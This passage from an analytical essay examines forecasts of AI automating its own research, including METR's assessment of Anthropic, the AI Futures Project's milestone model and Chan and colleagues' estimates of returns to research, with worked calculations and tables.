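If experiments instead become scarce in year 5, G falls back to 0.3. If staff and compute also grow only half as fast as before, the laboratory achieves 4.1 doublings in two years, fewer than any of the three forecasters predicted.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 new internet data may not accumulate fast enough to sustain even today's pace. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding when those attempts are checked, and agents can quickly test changes to AI systems. In fields such as biology, progress may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

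A limit of this kind may be almost undetectable in the data until it is close. Ord explains that a process can closely follow an exponential curve while its equation contains a small extra term that later dominates. In the simplest case, logistic growth, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling that the process has reached. Growth is 1% slower at 1% of the ceiling, which nobody would notice, and 10% slower at 10%, which is still within the error of most AI trends. If capability initially doubled every four months, it would take about 13 months to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, where the growth rate is half its initial value.

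The absence of visible bottlenecks is weak evidence that AI research will keep accelerating in the years ahead. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of METR's November assessment, METR saw no bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR could examine them.

A forecaster who extends the right curve can still misjudge what it implies. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could rapidly get better at optimising training code while improving slowly at messier work, perhaps because that work offers too little data to learn from. A curve based on coding and mathematics would then predict the loop's progress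 well but not its effects on the world. Narrow advances could spill over into broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, but the curve would not show when that will happen.

### Can human-led research predict research without humans?

Someone who believes in a threshold can accept all of this and still object to measuring G today. Nearly all the data come from laboratories where people choose the questions, notice bad results and decide what goes into the next model. These data show how a human-led laboratory responds to better AI, and gathering more of them would not show how a laboratory without people in those roles would respond.

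Removing people from AI research could also slow progress or speed it up. Mistakes that a person now catches could accumulate from one model to the next, or projects that now wait days for a decision could continue at once. A smooth curve from the period when people led the research cannot show which effect would be larger.

A reader made a related objection in a comment on an AI Futures Project forecast that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. The reader pointed out that any multiplier applied to zero programmers gives zero. By Amdahl's law, if AI instantly does 95% of a laboratory's work and staff do the rest, the laboratory runs 20 times as fast as before, but it would still finish nothing without its staff. A 20-fold speed-up therefore does not by itself show that the laboratory could do without them, and researchers would need evidence of AI working alone to show that.

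Gradualists can answer that such evidence is now arriving, because laboratories are handing research tasks to AI one at a time. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, with people doing little beyond supervising. Agents have also worked alone on whole projects. They succeeded when a program could score the results but failed on open-ended questions. Each of these trials is a small sample of research without people, and researchers can repeat it with every new model.

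Present trends are a good guide to the tasks that AI will take over next. They are a weaker guide to the last ones, because laboratories first hand over the work that is easiest to check. The first quarter of tasks to be automated is therefore a biased sample, and if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last tenth. Testing AI on the hardest decisions, such as what to include in a large training run, would be more informative about the end of the process than another year of data on coding.

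Some recent forecasts have been too low and others too high. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was well above Greenblatt's range. But Naam found that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimated how well OpenAI's agents do on real research tasks. Extrapolating the same trend can underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating performance in everyday research.

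### METR's forecasting pilot

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast how AI would accelerate its own development. They forecast the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. According to results quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

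The event requires software progress to speed up by more than the overall threefold increase, because AI research directly speeds up only software and chips take years to make. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold, software progress would have to become more than five times as fast to triple the overall rate. A forecast of this event therefore depends mainly on whether software research can speed up that much without faster growth in the supply of chips.

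Fifteen months later, METR estimated that capability scores at Anthropic were rising about twice as fast as before, and said a factor of three would not have surprised it. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, Anthropic may already be halfway to the pilot's threefold mark. That makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, although METR's estimate covers only one company and the two measures differ.

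### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research. The group's forecasting model handles the transition as a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
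- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) called this method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether that horizon would be finite. People also disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate.

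They now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects the date.

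| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| The remainder doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

All the alternatives come from the update. The uplift of 4 is from Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on METR's follow-up trial. The group derived the doubling time of 3.5 months by comparing two Anthropic surveys, and 32 is the median in its full model. The forecast depends most on the present uplift, with the highest and lowest values giving dates more than two and a half years apart. The doubling time is no more certain, since the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

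The full model also includes changes in the growth of staff and compute, and the help that AI gives to research. Uplift in this model grows roughly exponentially until AI can do almost all coding tasks, and then grows faster. Growth steepens without a sudden switch, but the steepness comes from an assumption about how difficult the last tasks are, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

In August the group also corrected an error that affects the argument from smooth curves. Earlier versions had assumed that AI was progressing only as fast as it would have without AI's help. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year with AI's help and eightfold without it. A forecaster who attributes a year's gain in time horizon to eightfold growth will underestimate how much effective compute each further gain requires. A simulation that then includes AI's help will predict milestones too early.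 If present growth already includes feedback from AI, a model has to separate out that feedback before adding more.

Another change makes the later stages slower. A laboratory has to train an AI system before it can benefit from better training methods, and the model now includes that delay. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also requires at least six months between the Automated Coder and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

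The group tried a third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

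In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 months to 4.5.

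Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, a substantial part of his revision. The change reflects his judgement of how far the trend must continue, which can't be determined from data on how fast it is rising.

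The largest change in forecasts came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They calculate that AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

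METR's estimate is consistent with very different dates. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. These are gains of 30% and 200%, so the larger gain is almost seven times the smaller, a difference of nearly three doublings. If the gain also doubles every five months, uncertainty about its starting value alone spreads the projected dates over more than a year.

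Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but questions whether they should be so sensitive to a few points on a graph. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing will interrupt the acceleration. She also calls for much more and much better evidence in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

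### The forecasts of Chan and colleagues

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that METR's time horizons will keep doubling about every three months, as they have since 2024. The table applies the same growth rate from February 2026, when the longest horizons were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. It counts a month as 160 working hours.

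| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028 at 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Almost five years | Five and a half months |
| 131 days | Seven months | Two and a half weeks |
| 196 days | Six weeks | Three days |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, the forecast that AI will handle months-long projects by mid-2028 is cautious at a 50% success rate and about right at 80%. At the average pace since 2019, AI would fall far short of the forecast at 80%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the faster trend lasts and whether success on METR's well-defined tasks carries over to research projects.

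Their other forecast begins at full automation. If returns to research stay at past levels and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation uses two averages from past AI research, 1.40 for how strongly progress responds to research labour and 1.01 for how quickly ideas become harder to find. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, as it does today, all 8.5 take 17 months.

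Dividing 1.40 by 1.01 gives the returns to research, about 1.4. The same method gives very different times for other values if ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

| Returns to research | Time from full automation to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | Two and a half years |
| 1.05 | Almost ten years |
| Below 1 | Never |

The estimated returns that Chan and colleagues use for three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but each is highly uncertain, and only one of the three 90% intervals excludes values below one. The underlying study measured research labour by counting people who had published in each field, which can miss contributions from neighbouring fields. It also measured how efficiently laboratories train models, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run them. Most such estimates omit improvements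 made after the main training run, so the true returns could also be higher.

The threshold objection applies fully here, because the estimates describe human researchers and the forecast is about a laboratory that no longer needs them. Chan and colleagues assume that AI labour would have the same returns. AI progress could accelerate faster than they calculate if capability matters more than numbers, for example if one exceptional researcher can solve a problem that a thousand mediocre ones cannot. It could accelerate more slowly if many copies of one model pursue the same ideas.

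The calculation also starts from today's pace, which leaves out any speedup from partial automation before full automation arrives. If partial automation had already doubled the pace by then, the tenfold pace would come about eight months after full automation instead of 17. Adding 17 months to mid-2028 does not give a date for the tenfold pace either. AI that can complete months-long projects may still be unable to choose which projects are worth doing, and the 17 months start only when it can do both.
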